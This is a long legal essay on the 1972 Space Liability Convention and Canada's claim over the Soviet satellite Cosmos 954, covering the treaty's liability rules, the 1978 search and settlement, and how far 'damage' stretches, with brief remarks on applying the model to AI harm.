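# The 1972 Space Liability Convention and the Cosmos 954 claim as a model for AI harm

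## What the Space Liability Convention says

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a 1972 treaty usually called the Liability Convention, requires states to pay for damage done by the rockets and satellites they launch. States could sign it in London, Moscow or Washington from 29 March 1972, and it took effect on 1 September that year. According to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), negotiations ran from 1963 to 1972, and the General Assembly reached agreement in 1971. Canada brought the only claim ever made under the treaty, after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over the country's north in 1978.

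The treaty had 100 parties on 1 January 2025, up from 98 four years earlier, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). They include all the large launching powers. Overheid.nl's *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects*, the Dutch government's record of the parties and when they joined, lists ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union on 9 October 1973. Canada followed in February 1975, almost three years before Cosmos 954 fell on its territory, and China in December 1988.

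The parent treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, had 116 parties on the same date. At least sixteen states have therefore accepted its general principle of liability but not the detailed rules of the 1972 convention.

### When a state answers for a private company

Suppose a chemical company poisons a river that flows into the next country. Under general international law, the company's home state is not responsible for the company's conduct merely because the plant is on its territory. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and ministries, and for people who act on its instructions or under its control. It also owes other states due diligence, which means it must take reasonable measures to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming them. A government that never inspected the plant may have broken that duty. If the government had sensible rules and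 enforced them, the neighbour has no claim against it, however severe the damage, and the victims can only sue the company.

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each party bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private operators need authorization and continuing supervision from the appropriate state. The *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, records that some delegations wanted to stress Article VI because non-governmental bodies now do so much in orbit.

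Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch is liable for damage the object does to another party to the treaty or its people. The Liability Convention sets out this principle in detail.

The two articles have different triggers, and much of the later argument depends on this difference. *State responsibility*, the subject of Article VI, is a state's answerability for breaking an international obligation, for example by ignoring a ban or neglecting a duty of supervision. *Liability* in the sense of Article VII is a duty to pay for harm, even if the activity that caused it was lawful. The negotiators wrote the rules for careful states as well as careless ones, and recognized in the preamble to the Liability Convention that space objects may on occasion cause damage "notwithstanding the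 precautionary measures" of the states that launch them.

The link to the state also differs, because Article VI covers a state's national activities in space, while Article VII bases liability on the state's connection to the launch. A state can therefore owe compensation for damage caused by a satellite that a foreign company built, owns and operates, if the rocket left from its territory. The Liability Convention has no special clause on private operators. It does not need one for launches from a party's territory, because that ground of liability applies whoever the operator is.

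### What the claimant has to establish

The definitions in Article I of the Liability Convention determine which objects, states and kinds of loss can give rise to a state's claim for compensation.

A *space object* includes its component parts, its launch vehicle and the parts of that vehicle. A spent rocket stage counts, and so does a tank that has come loose from it. "Launching" includes attempted launching, so the treaty covers a rocket that fails a minute after lift-off, before reaching space, and falls on a foreign fishing boat.

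The *launching State* is a state that launches the object or procures its launch, or one from whose territory or facility the object is launched. One launch can have three or four launching States. For example, the owner's government might buy the launch from a second country, whose rocket flies from a third. The treaty has no provision for a state to stop being a launching State, such as when the satellite is transferred to a new owner in orbit. The meaning of "procure" is less clear, particularly when a private company bought the launch and its government only licensed it.

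The convention defines *damage* as loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property, whether the property belongs to a state, a person, a company or an international organisation. The definition does not mention harm to the environment as such, lost profits, or the cost of searching for debris that hurt nobody. Canada and the Soviet Union later disagreed over the last of these.

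### Absolute liability on the ground, fault in space

What the claimant must prove next depends on where the damage happened. Under Article II, a launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight, which means it must pay even without proof of fault and has very few defences.

A hypothetical case shows how this reduces what the victim must prove. A company in country A builds a weather satellite, obtains its licence, passes every inspection and launches from A's coast. Nine years later the satellite comes down as planned, but a fuel tank survives the heat, goes through the roof of a dairy in country B and kills eleven cows. B has to show that the tank came from a satellite for which A is a launching State, and what the roof and the cows were worth. A then owes B compensation, even if the engineers did everything anyone could have done.

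Article III sets *fault liability* for damage away from the earth's surface, where one state's space object hits another's or harms the people and property aboard. The launching State pays only if the damage is due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". If the same weather satellite, still in orbit, strikes a communications satellite that B launched, B must show that someone on A's side was at fault. For example, the operator may have had a collision warning two days ahead and enough fuel to move the satellite, but left it where it was. If a speck of rock had wrecked the thrusters a week earlier and nobody could have steered, B bears its own loss. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is the natural basis for counting a private operator among the persons for whom A is responsible.

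The usual justification for requiring proof of fault in orbit but not on the ground is that people on the ground took no part in spaceflight and could not avoid falling debris, while satellite operators chose to put hardware in a dangerous place. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a satellite owner with a hard case to prove, because the negotiators did not define fault or set a standard of care for operators in orbit.

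### Several states, one victim

Space projects often have several national partners. Under Article V of the Liability Convention, states that launch an object jointly are *jointly and severally liable*, so the victim's state may demand the whole sum from any one of them, and the victim does not have to work out which to blame. A state that lends its territory or facility counts as a participant in the joint launch. The state that pays can then recover the other partners' shares from them. The partners may agree on those shares in advance, but their agreement does not reduce what the claimant can demand from each.

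Article IV covers collisions that damage a third country. Suppose satellites belonging to countries A and B collide in orbit and the wreckage does $90 million in damage to a port in country C. Both A and B are absolutely liable to C, and C may collect the full $90 million from A alone. A and B then divide the compensation between themselves according to how far each was at fault, or equally, at $45 million each, if that can't be established. If the wreckage had hit C's satellite instead of its port, C would have had to prove that A or B was at fault.

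International organisations can take on the same obligations by declaration, as the European Space Agency did in 1976, according to the Dutch list. A claimant must present its claim to the organisation first. If the organisation has not paid the sum due within six months, the claimant may pursue any member states that are parties to the treaty.

### A narrow defence and two groups left out

A launching State facing absolute liability has one defense, under Article VI of the Liability Convention (not the Article VI discussed above). It is excused from paying to the extent it proves that the damage resulted from gross negligence by the claimant state or the people it represents, or from something they did or failed to do with intent to cause damage. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. If B's farmhands had cut open the fallen tank with a torch after their own police had warned them to stay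 away, A could ask for a reduction.

The Convention omits most of the defences a lawyer would look for. A launching State is liable even if the damage resulted from a storm, a defect that the science of the day could not have detected, or a stranger's interference. If a hacker in a third country seized A's satellite and steered it down onto the dairy, A would still owe B the money. The one available defence is lost if the damage came from activities that broke international law, including the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty, so wrongdoing still matters in a treaty that is otherwise about paying for accidents.

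Article VII of the Convention excludes two groups of victims. The first is the launching State's own nationals, so if the tank lands on a farm inside A, the farmer has only the remedies that A's domestic law provides. The second is foreigners who are taking part in the operation of the space object, or who are near a planned launch or recovery area at the launching State's invitation. A tourist from B walking across the farm in A would be covered, because the first exclusion depends on the victim's nationality rather than on where the harm occurs.

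### Who claims, how soon and how much

The dairy owner in B cannot use the Liability Convention directly. Only a state can claim, and it does so by *espousal*, taking up the injured person's claim as its own against another state. Under Article VIII, the victim's state of nationality may claim first. If it does not, the state where the damage occurred may do so. If neither has claimed or announced that it will, a state may claim for its permanent residents. Article VIII permits these claims but does not require them, so a government is free to drop the matter to protect its relations with the launching State.

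The victim can also sue in the launching State's own courts. A state can bring a treaty claim without anyone having tried those courts first, but not while a case over the same damage is pending there.

Article X gives a state one year to file a claim, counted from the date of the damage or from the identification of the launching State. If the state did not know of the damage or could not tell whose object caused it, the year starts when it learns the facts or could reasonably have been expected to learn them. The deadline applies even if the full extent of the damage is not yet known. That alone would be harsh for slow harm, such as illness after exposure to radiation, so a claimant that files in time may revise its figures until one year after the full extent is known.

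Article XII calls for compensation, determined by international law and "the principles of justice and equity", that restores the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. The Convention makes a state liable and sets no cap on compensation. Treaties of the same period on oil spills and nuclear accidents instead made the shipowner or plant operator liable and allowed a cap.

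The Convention promises full reparation, but only for the short list of harms that Article I defines as damage. A state that has spent millions on a clean-up must therefore first show that its costs fall within that definition. The rules on enforcement are also much weaker than the rules on liability. If talks fail for a year, either side may demand a three-member Claims Commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it should be. Otherwise the commission makes a recommendation, which the two states must consider in good faith.

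Lawyers who work on AI harm look at this treaty because it makes a state pay for a private company's accident abroad without proof that anyone did wrong. Under the ordinary rules, the injured state would have to show that the company's home state had itself broken an obligation, such as its duty of due diligence.

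## Cosmos 954: the fall, the search and Canada's claim

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a naval radar satellite, from the Baikonur cosmodrome on 18 September 1977. It tracked foreign warships and sent their positions to Soviet ships and submarines, though TASS, the state news agency, described it as a satellite with scientific equipment on board. The radar used a great deal of power and worked from a low orbit, about 270 km up. At that height, drag on solar panels large enough to power it would have brought the satellite down too early, so the designers gave it a small nuclear reactor. The satellite weighed about four tonnes, including a 1,250 kg nuclear power plant (Pietkiewicz 2023, *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*).

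The designers had two plans for getting rid of the reactor. At the end of the mission, a rocket motor would push it up to a "burial" orbit between 750 and 1,000 km, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the heat of re-entry would destroy it high in the atmosphere. Controllers lost the satellite on 28 October, less than six weeks after launch, and the reactor never reached the higher orbit. On 6 January 1978 the satellite lost pressure and began to fall faster, with only the heat of re-entry left to destroy the reactor.

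American analysts calculated from the satellite's motion that it would fall by the end of January. The United States asked the Soviet Union about the satellite on 12 and 17 January. The Soviet Union replied that the reactor ran on uranium-235, that it would disintegrate, and that any pollution would be minimal. On 18 January the United States warned its NATO allies, including Canada, as well as Australia, New Zealand and Japan. American specialists saw no point in alarming the public when nobody could say where the satellite would land, and the governments kept quiet. Japan's foreign minister, Sonoda, admitted that they had kept quiet three days after the fall, according to a news dispatch in the CIA's public archive. He also wanted Japan to move quickly to ratify a treaty on compensation for damage caused by space objects.

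Canada's government therefore had six days' notice, all of it from Washington. The people living under the satellite's path had none.

At 11:53 GMT on 24 January the satellite entered Canadian airspace north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off the Pacific coast, and broke up as it flew north-east. Debris fell along a 600 km line from Great Slave Lake to Baker Lake, and some landed in Alberta and Saskatchewan. The search covered 124,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England.

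### Eight weeks of questions

Canada later described its dealings with Moscow in a formal Statement of Claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, publishes with the settlement as *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). On the day of the fall, a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador that Ottawa was surprised that it had received no notice, and asked for precise information about the reactor. The ambassador replied later that day that Moscow had expected re-entry on 24 January and had thought that any surviving parts might come down near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. The ambassador said that there should be no sizeable hazard and that the Soviet Union was ready to send specialists to help clean up and remove the remains.

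Canada did not accept the offer. Its officials replied that they urgently needed to know the amount and composition of the fuel, the kind of shielding, the type of radiation to look for and how large an area the debris might cover. Canadian diplomats asked again on 27 January, and in writing on 8 and 28 February. Moscow answered none of these questions in its first official note, on 20 February. According to Pietkiewicz, it only expressed regret that Canada was searching without Soviet specialists.

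The Soviet Union gave Canada some technical details on 21 March, eight weeks after the fall, including that the fuel was uranium-235. It had already told the United States this in January. Canada asked for more in April and received a fuller answer on 31 May. By then the main search had been over for six weeks, and Canada had spent about 86 per cent of the operation's total cost.

Under absolute liability, this silence did not affect whether the Soviet Union owed compensation, though it may have affected how much. Canada complained in its Statement of Claim that the Soviet Union had given no warning and answered late, and so had failed to limit the harm, but it did not claim a separate sum for this.

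### Operation Morning Light

President Carter called Prime Minister Trudeau within half an hour of the re-entry to offer help, and Canada accepted at once. American crews and equipment joined the Canadian Armed Forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board in a search that the military named Operation Morning Light. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis in the *McGill Law Journal* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), puts the cost of the American help at about $3 million. The United States never made repayment a condition of its help, and Canada left the American costs out of its claim.

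Phase I lasted from 24 January to 20 April 1978. High-flying U-2 aircraft searched the air for radioactive dust and found none. Four Hercules transport planes carrying gamma-ray spectrometers, which detect radiation from the ground below, flew 608 sorties at around 300 metres. Ground teams investigated unusual readings. Several landed on the tundra or a frozen lake and found nothing, because the data were hard to interpret and the equipment kept failing in the cold. Some theorists had predicted that pieces of the reactor core would leave craters at least a metre deep, but nobody found any.

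By the end of March the teams had collected more than a hundred fragments weighing about 65 kg. Twelve were large, and ten of those were radioactive. Legion Magazine reports that one was radioactive enough to kill a person within a few hours of contact. After the thaw interrupted the work, Phase II ran from 21 April to 15 October.

Searchers recovered very little of the core. *Legion Magazine* reports that an estimated 0.1 per cent of the nuclear power source was recovered, while Pietkiewicz applies the same percentage to the 65 kg of debris. If the power source means the satellite's 50 kg of uranium, both figures come to a few tens of grams. A preliminary report in September 1978 concluded that the reactor had burned up and that particles less than a millimetre across had settled on the snow and been carried away by meltwater in April and May. Schwartz and Berlin wrote more cautiously in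 1982 that the location of much of the core was still unknown.

The long search raised Soviet suspicions, since the wreckage of a spy satellite could have intelligence value. Schwartz and Berlin thought Moscow may have seen the operation partly as a hunt for secrets, but they found no evidence that a substantial part of the claimed costs went on intelligence. According to Pietkiewicz, Soviet military intelligence discussed sending special forces to Canada to collect the fragments in secret, but dropped the idea. The Soviet embassy meanwhile told Canada that Moscow had no interest in the debris and that Canada could do what it liked with it.

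### The bill

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, with a diplomatic note of the same date. A second note, of 15 March, only added the schedule of Phase II costs and a list of the debris. The American Society of International Law reprinted both notes in *Canada* (1979). The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported the filing on 25 January in *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979). Some accounts, including the main text of Schwartz and Berlin's article, mistakenly give 23 March, though a footnote in that article dates the Statement of Claim to January.

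Canada filed its claim one day before the first anniversary of the fall, within the Liability Convention's one-year deadline. A claim filed in March would have been open to challenge as too late.

| | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $12,048,239.11 | $4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II | $1,921,904.55 | $1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Both phases | $13,970,143.66 | $6,041,174.70 | 43% |

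Canada left more than half of the cost out of its claim because it asked only for *incremental* costs, meaning money it would not have spent if the satellite had stayed in orbit. For example, the claim excluded the salary of an air force navigator flying on a Hercules over Great Slave Lake in February, because Canada would have paid it anyway. The claim included overtime, extra travel and rented equipment. The two phases probably look so different in the table because the first relied heavily on aircraft and crews that the government already had.

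A Canadian yearbook note, *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), traces Canada's choice to claim only its additional costs to a strict reading of the promise of full reparation in Article XII of the Liability Convention. Canada would have paid its soldiers even without the crash. The approach also had the practical advantage of leaving Moscow few items to dispute. Schwartz and Berlin considered the claim modest and thought Canada would have been justified in adding interest.

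### Four legal grounds for one sum

Canada supported the same $6 million with several legal arguments, so that if one failed another might still succeed.

Canada based its claim mainly on absolute liability under Article II of the Liability Convention. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. The claim's weak point was that the search costs might not fit the treaty's definition of damage. The other grounds offered ways around this problem.

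Canada also relied on the broader rule in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which does not define damage.

Canada's third ground, which did not come from the space treaties, was that the satellite had violated its sovereignty. Canada said that the trespass alone was a violation, as were the hazardous debris and the interference with its right to decide what happens on its territory. It argued that a violation of sovereignty creates a duty to pay compensation.

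Finally, Canada claimed that absolute liability for high-risk activities, particularly in space and with nuclear energy, had become a general principle of international law. It pointed to the many states that had joined the Liability Convention and to other treaties with a similar rule.

Schwartz and Berlin called the claim for mere trespass "extremely weak", and their reasons are convincing. The nearest precedents depended on real harm. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada had to pay for crop damage in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia, but the tribunal limited its rule to cases with serious consequences. In the Lake Lanoux case, between France and Spain, the tribunal accepted that an upstream state may change a river's flow if it does not seriously injure its neighbour. Australia and New Zealand had complained in 1973 about fallout from French nuclear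 tests in terms very similar to Canada's, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the point because France promised to stop testing in the atmosphere.

One precedent did help Canada. The United States had paid it $25,000 over the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian-registered ship that smuggled liquor, although Canada itself had lost no money. But an American revenue vessel had sunk the ship on purpose. A state can reasonably take a deliberate sinking as an affront, but not the fall of a satellite that its owner had hoped would burn up.

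The rest of the sovereignty argument was much stronger. Schwartz and Berlin thought that, without a space treaty, Canada would have had a strong case under general international law for recovering its clean-up costs. The contamination had made the land less useful, and a state may recover what it reasonably spends to repair such harm.

Schwartz and Berlin objected that Canada could not use general law in this way, because both countries had joined a treaty on the subject. States had spent years bargaining over the Liability Convention, which gives claimants the advantage of absolute liability but protects launching States with a closed definition of damage. That bargain would mean little if a claimant could use absolute liability and then rely on other law to escape the definition. They applied the same reasoning to the Outer Space Treaty, because the Liability Convention was meant to spell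 out that treaty's general rule on liability, and when one treaty follows another on the same subject, the earlier one usually applies only where it is compatible with the later. Canada's position was especially awkward because it had filed its claim under the Liability Convention.

On this view, Canada could still use general international law to argue about how much the Soviet Union owed, because Article XII refers to international law for the measure of compensation. Canada could also argue that negotiators who wanted full compensation for victims were unlikely to have meant to leave it far worse off than it would have been without a treaty. Schwartz and Berlin believed that Canada should recover its clean-up costs under the Convention.

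Canada's claim that absolute liability was a general principle added little to its case, because the Soviet Union had already accepted absolute liability by treaty. Such a principle would matter far more for a technology with no liability treaty, such as AI, because it would bind states that had signed nothing. Schwartz and Berlin partly agreed with Canada. They saw a strong case for strict liability if, for example, a satellite damaged a country outside the space treaties. But Canada applied the principle to high-risk activities generally, and its evidence does not support a claim that broad. A government can agree to pay for damage from its satellites without accepting liability for other hazards, such as its chemical plants. And many of the treaties on other dangerous activities make the operator liable, not the state.

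### The Soviet reply and the settlement

The Soviet Union never denied that the debris was its own. A Soviet academician, Fedorov, acknowledged it at a UN subcommittee on 14 February 1978, and the Soviet embassy did so again in a note of 31 May. So Canada did not have to prove where the fragments came from, although one had Cyrillic lettering.

The note of 31 May also contained the Soviet argument most relevant to the size of Canada's claim. Soviet specialists estimated from Canada's data that radiation levels would generally be safe for the population, and said that in a similar case in the Soviet Union they would stop searching at once. If they were right, much of Canada's spending had only reassured the public. Canada could answer that some fragments were lethal, and that nobody could have known which parts of the area were safe without searching them.

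In a reply of 2 May 1979 the Soviet Union described the fall as an "unintentional emergency landing". It also referred to the rules in the Outer Space Treaty and the 1968 Rescue and Return Agreement that require states to help astronauts who land on their territory and to return space objects on request. These rules suggest that an accidental landing is not an offence, which weakens Canada's claim for trespass but does much less to weaken a claim for compensation. Schwartz and Berlin suspected that Moscow had in mind the old rule that a ship in distress may enter a foreign port without permission. Even if that rule covers satellites, a captain who enters a port in distress may still have to pay for damage the ship does there.

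Canada evidently did not consider this an answer to its claim. Citing the Canadian foreign ministry, Christol (1980) reports in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* that no substantial response had come by September 1979, and that one promised that month had still not arrived by 31 October.

Talks opened in February 1980 and continued in June and November. More than a year had passed since the claim, so Canada could have demanded a Claims Commission, but it kept negotiating. It had reserved the right to ask for interest and costs if a commission met.

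On 2 April 1981 the Canadian ambassador, Geoffrey Pearson, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, N. S. Ryzhov, signed a protocol in Moscow. Under its three articles, the Soviet Union would pay C$3 million, Canada would accept the money "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of Cosmos 954, and the agreement would take effect on signature (Government of Canada, 1981).

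Canada received 49.7 per cent of what it had claimed and 21.5 per cent of what the operation had cost it. The yearbook note warns against treating this as proof that the Liability Convention pays badly, and mentions earlier lump-sum settlements, the question of how long to keep negotiating and the politics of the talks. That is fair, but because these factors may also have affected the settlement, nobody can tell how much of the discount was due to doubts about the law.

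In the final settlement, which covered "all matters", Canada also gave up the right it had reserved in 1979 to claim again if further damage appeared. That right mattered because much of the reactor core was unaccounted for and radiation can take years to make people ill.

Canada claimed no compensation for northern residents. Every dollar in the claim was a cost to a federal department or agency, and the protocol provides for payment to the Government of Canada without setting anything aside for individuals. At Baker Lake, according to an officer's account that Schwartz and Berlin cite, Indigenous residents asked the military what radiation would do to the caribou, to the fish and to themselves. Schwartz and Berlin noted that Canadians had done little research on the psychological effects of the crash in the north. They thought that this kind of anxiety might count as an impairment of health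 under the Convention, but Canada did not claim for it.

### Whether anyone applied the treaty

Pietkiewicz disputes the usual view among lawyers that Cosmos 954 was the one time a state used the Liability Convention. The protocol does not mention the Convention, give a legal basis for the payment or admit liability, and no Claims Commission ever met. Pietkiewicz argues that the two governments settled the matter by diplomacy, and that the treaty's provisions are "dead" because nobody has used them.

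A government that wanted to settle a dispute could have signed the protocol's three articles even if the Liability Convention had never existed. The Soviet Union did not concede that contaminated land is damaged property, or that it owed Canada for the search. No tribunal heard the case, so there is still no ruling on either question.

But Pietkiewicz goes too far in concluding that nobody used the treaty. Under the Convention, claimants must try diplomacy first, so a claim that ends in a negotiated payment has followed the treaty's normal course. Most lawsuits also settle, often with no admission of liability, and that doesn't mean the law had no part in them. Pietkiewicz also writes in the same article that the Convention "formed a reliable foundation for settlement", which is hard to reconcile with calling it dead.

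Canada's conduct is better evidence than the wording of the protocol. Canada named the Convention as its principal ground, filed one day before the Convention's time limit expired, and left out more than half of its costs because of how it read Article XII. Absolute liability also shaped what the two sides argued about, because Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers or controllers had done something wrong with a secret military reactor. Under a fault rule, it would have had to show this using evidence that only the Soviet Union held, and the cause of the satellite's failure is still uncertain.

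Canada invoked the treaty, and the Soviet Union paid without ever accepting that the treaty required it to. As a precedent, the case supports the modest claim that a powerful state may pay for an accident abroad when a treaty has removed the argument about fault. It is much weaker authority on what such a state must pay for, because both governments accepted C$3 million without ever explaining how they had reached that figure.

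## Which of Canada's costs counted as damage

Cosmos 954 injured nobody and caused no property damage in the strict sense, as Pedrazzi notes in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (2008), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law. Canada claimed only the money its own departments had spent finding and removing debris. Under the Liability Convention, the Soviet Union owed those costs only if they fell within the treaty's definition of damage.

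### A short definition and a generous promise

Under Article I(a), damage means "loss of or damage to property", as well as death, injury and any "other impairment of health". Article XII requires the launching State to pay enough to restore the victim to "the condition which would have existed if the damage had not occurred".

Commentators think the two articles can give different results because an accident can leave a victim worse off through losses that Article I(a) does not list. Suppose a fuel tank from a foreign rocket lands in a wheat field and flattens $2,000 worth of crop. The army then spends $90,000 searching the neighbouring farms for a second tank that does not exist. The farmer is owed $2,000. Full restoration seems to require paying the government its $90,000 too, since it would not have spent that money if the rocket had never flown, but nothing on the neighbouring farms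 was harmed. Read literally, Article XII also compares the victim's position with what it would have been without the damage, rather than without the crash. The army would have made the same search if the tank had missed the wheat and landed on a grass verge, so the damage to the crop did not cause the $90,000 loss.

Lawyers who favour a broad reading cite the treaty's purpose, since its preamble promises victims "a full and equitable measure of compensation". Arnold Agaba, a space lawyer, argues in McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* (2025) that this concern for victims supports a wide scope of recovery. Those who favour a narrow reading rely on Article I's definition of "damage", because Article XII uses the same word.

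Perry's (2025) survey of liability for space activities, *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, concludes that compensation has to match the extent of the harm, which rules out punitive damages. A minority of writers think a Claims Commission could award them.

### How Canada got from radioactive debris to a search bill

In its Statement of Claim, which JAXA publishes, Canada first argued that the debris was dangerous. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and tests at the Whiteshell nuclear research centre in Manitoba confirmed that some of the debris was highly dangerous. Canada then argued that such debris, lying in the open, made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was "damage to property".

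Canada next invoked mitigation, the rule that a victim must take reasonable steps to limit its losses. It said this rule obliged it to search for the debris, remove it, test it and clean up without delay. Finally, it argued that the work had restored the land, as far as possible, to its earlier condition. That is the standard in Article XII, so the cost of the work was the right measure of compensation. Canada claimed only costs that were reasonable, proximately caused by the crash and calculable with reasonable certainty.

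Canada added two supporting points, but neither is strong. It said that its domestic law required the operations, but a state can't increase what another state owes under a treaty by passing its own laws. It also said that Article VI requires a claimant to take reasonable care, but the article reduces compensation only if the claimant was grossly negligent or intended to cause damage, which is a much lower standard. A government that knowingly left lethal metal near a village might fail that standard, but one that searched a little less thoroughly than Canada did would not.

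The claim that contaminated land is damaged property is more persuasive. A frozen lake with a radioactive fragment on it is physically intact, but nobody can safely fish there, and the owner of a poisoned field would call it damaged. Pedrazzi thinks the definition was written mainly with physical impact in mind, but possibly also contamination that follows an impact.

### Why a search may not be damage

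The Soviet Union could have conceded that contaminated land is damaged property and still refused to pay for most of the search, because most of the ground Canada searched turned out to be clean. Spending money to find out whether harm exists, or to prevent it, is not a loss of property or damage to it. Calling the search mitigation would not make clean ground damaged property, because mitigation reduces a loss the victim has already suffered and affects only how much the victim can recover.

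Canada said the operations were meant to identify the damage, limit it, reduce the risk of more, and restore the affected areas. Limiting the damage and restoring the areas fit the Convention fairly well. Reducing the risk of further damage is harder to fit because it concerns harm that had not happened, and Canada openly relied on its "reasonable apprehension" of such harm.

A 1969 convention on oil pollution could weaken Canada's case because it expressly counts the cost of preventive measures as damage. The Liability Convention, finished two years later, has no such provision, so a tribunal could infer that its negotiators left prevention out on purpose. But they may not have thought about it. According to Perry, they were mostly concerned with fragments of foreign, state-launched objects causing physical injury on their territory.

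The 1968 Rescue and Return Agreement requires the launching authority to pay recovery costs, but only if it has asked for its object back. The Soviet Union had told Canada that it did not want the debris.

Canada's best answer is that nobody could tell the clean ground from the contaminated ground without searching both. If a lorry sheds broken glass somewhere in a ten-hectare hayfield, the farmer can't safely mow any of it until someone has found the glass, even if the glass covers only a few square metres. This argument is strong for the land along the satellite's track, where searchers had good reason to expect debris, but weaker for the edges of the search area, where they were unlikely to find any.

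The narrow reading also has the perverse result that a government could claim for a child's injuries if it waited until the child picked up a lethal fragment, but could not claim the cost of finding the fragment first. Negotiators who wanted to protect victims are unlikely to have intended that. On balance, Canada deserved to recover the cost of a reasonable search, but it needed a generous reading of the treaty to do so.

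### Clean-up costs since 1981

Scholars still disagree about how to classify Canada's clean-up costs. Perry suggests that they may have been a *purely economic loss*, meaning money lost without physical harm to the claimant's own person or property, and that the Convention does not cover such losses. Perry also suggests that they could instead be the cost of repairing property that nobody owned. Schwartz and Berlin preferred to treat them as the cost of removing damage to Canadian territory.

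In December 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in outer space that supported Canada's position. Under Principle 9(3), compensation includes properly documented spending on "search, recovery and clean-up operations", along with the cost of help from other countries. Pedrazzi considers that this resolved the doubt about the Convention and that its importance "cannot be overstated".

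The principles don't settle the question, because they are not binding and concern only nuclear power sources. A state that spends $5 million looking for a tank of toxic rocket fuel can argue from them only by analogy. A launching State could even cite them against such a claim, arguing that governments would not have needed a special rule for nuclear accidents if the Convention already covered every search. Still, a tribunal hearing the Cosmos 954 claim today would probably give the principle considerable weight, because it deals with almost exactly this case.

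### Harm to land and wildlife that nobody owns

A state governs its whole territory but does not necessarily own everything in it. Canada did not separate the two when it treated unusable territory as damaged property. The difference may have mattered little in the Northwest Territories, where the federal government owned most of the land, but it matters much more for wild animals and for places outside any country. If a rocket stage leaks fuel into the middle of the Pacific and kills a shoal of tuna, the fish are nobody's property, and the definition of damage in Article I(a) has no other category that covers them.

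The 1992 principles do not fill this gap, because they deal with expenses. If Canada had found that radiation had killed caribou and decided that nothing could be done, it would have had no expenses to claim. A launching State can therefore owe more for contamination that someone cleans up than for contamination that cannot be repaired.

### Indirect and purely economic loss

Suppose a falling tank sinks a fishing boat worth $200,000. The owner also loses $50,000 of income while waiting for a new boat, and a cannery that would have bought the catch loses $30,000. The boat is a direct loss. The owner's lost income is indirect, because it follows from the loss of the boat. The cannery's loss is purely economic, because the tank damaged nothing the cannery owned.

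The Liability Convention does not use the words "direct" or "indirect". The 1952 Rome Convention, on damage that foreign aircraft do on the ground, had limited compensation to direct consequences, so the absence of such a limit in the Liability Convention helps claimants with indirect losses. Christol argued that a claimant can recover both kinds of loss if the space object caused them. Pedrazzi also treats the question as one of causation, but requires a sufficiently direct link between the space object and the loss.

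The boat's owner has a good claim for all $250,000. The owner lost property, which satisfies Article I(a), and would have had the income without that loss, so Article XII supports paying for the income too. The cannery has no property damage, so Perry is right that the Convention does not cover its loss, however easily the cannery can prove the cause.

Agaba considers it unsettled whether the Convention covers indirect damage, but takes Canada's claim as a sign that it may. The claim is weak evidence for this, because a claimant state will naturally ask for as much as it can plausibly justify, and the Soviet Union never accepted the theory behind the request.

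### Fear and mental illness

"Other impairment of health" is wide enough to include a diagnosable mental illness. It would be odd if someone whose house was crushed could claim for a broken wrist but not for the years of severe depression that followed. But Perry considers it unclear whether the phrase covers mental anguish or the grief of someone whose relative was injured by the object. National courts also differ on how much to award for such harm, and the treaty sets no scale.

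Worry without illness is harder to fit within the definition of damage. Schwartz and Berlin recount that New Zealand, in its case against French nuclear testing, asserted a right not to suffer "apprehension, anxiety and concern" from fallout, but never got a ruling on it. The people of Baker Lake who feared for their caribou and fish would have needed at least medical evidence to claim for that fear, and nobody presented any for them.

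### Lost data and interrupted services

If a satellite's radio signals drown out the navigation signals that ships use to enter a port, and a ship runs aground as a result, the torn hull is clearly damaged property. But lawyers disagree about whether a satellite "causes" damage under the Convention when it acts only through radio waves, and Pedrazzi describes the question as open.

If the ships wait outside the port for two days, a second problem is that nobody has lost any property. The shipping companies have lost time and money, which is purely economic loss. A bank that can't process payments because a satellite link has failed also suffers purely economic loss.

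A claim for lost data is easier to make when hardware is also damaged. If falling debris destroys a server, its owner can claim for the machine and can argue under Article XII for the cost of restoring the files. If a malfunctioning satellite corrupts the files but leaves the machine working, the owner has to persuade a tribunal that data are property, a question the negotiators had little reason to consider in 1971. This uncertainty about data is one of the largest obstacles to using the Convention's definition of damage for AI harm.

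### Canada's bill under two readings

The Statement of Claim divides Canada's costs by phase rather than by task, so nobody can calculate from it exactly how much Canada could have recovered under each reading. The table below sorts the tasks instead. Under the narrow reading, contaminated land is damaged property, but Canada could recover only the cost of repairing it. Under the broad reading, Canada could also recover the cost of reasonable search and prevention. Under a still stricter reading, contaminated land is not damaged property, and Canada could have recovered nothing.

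| Cost | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
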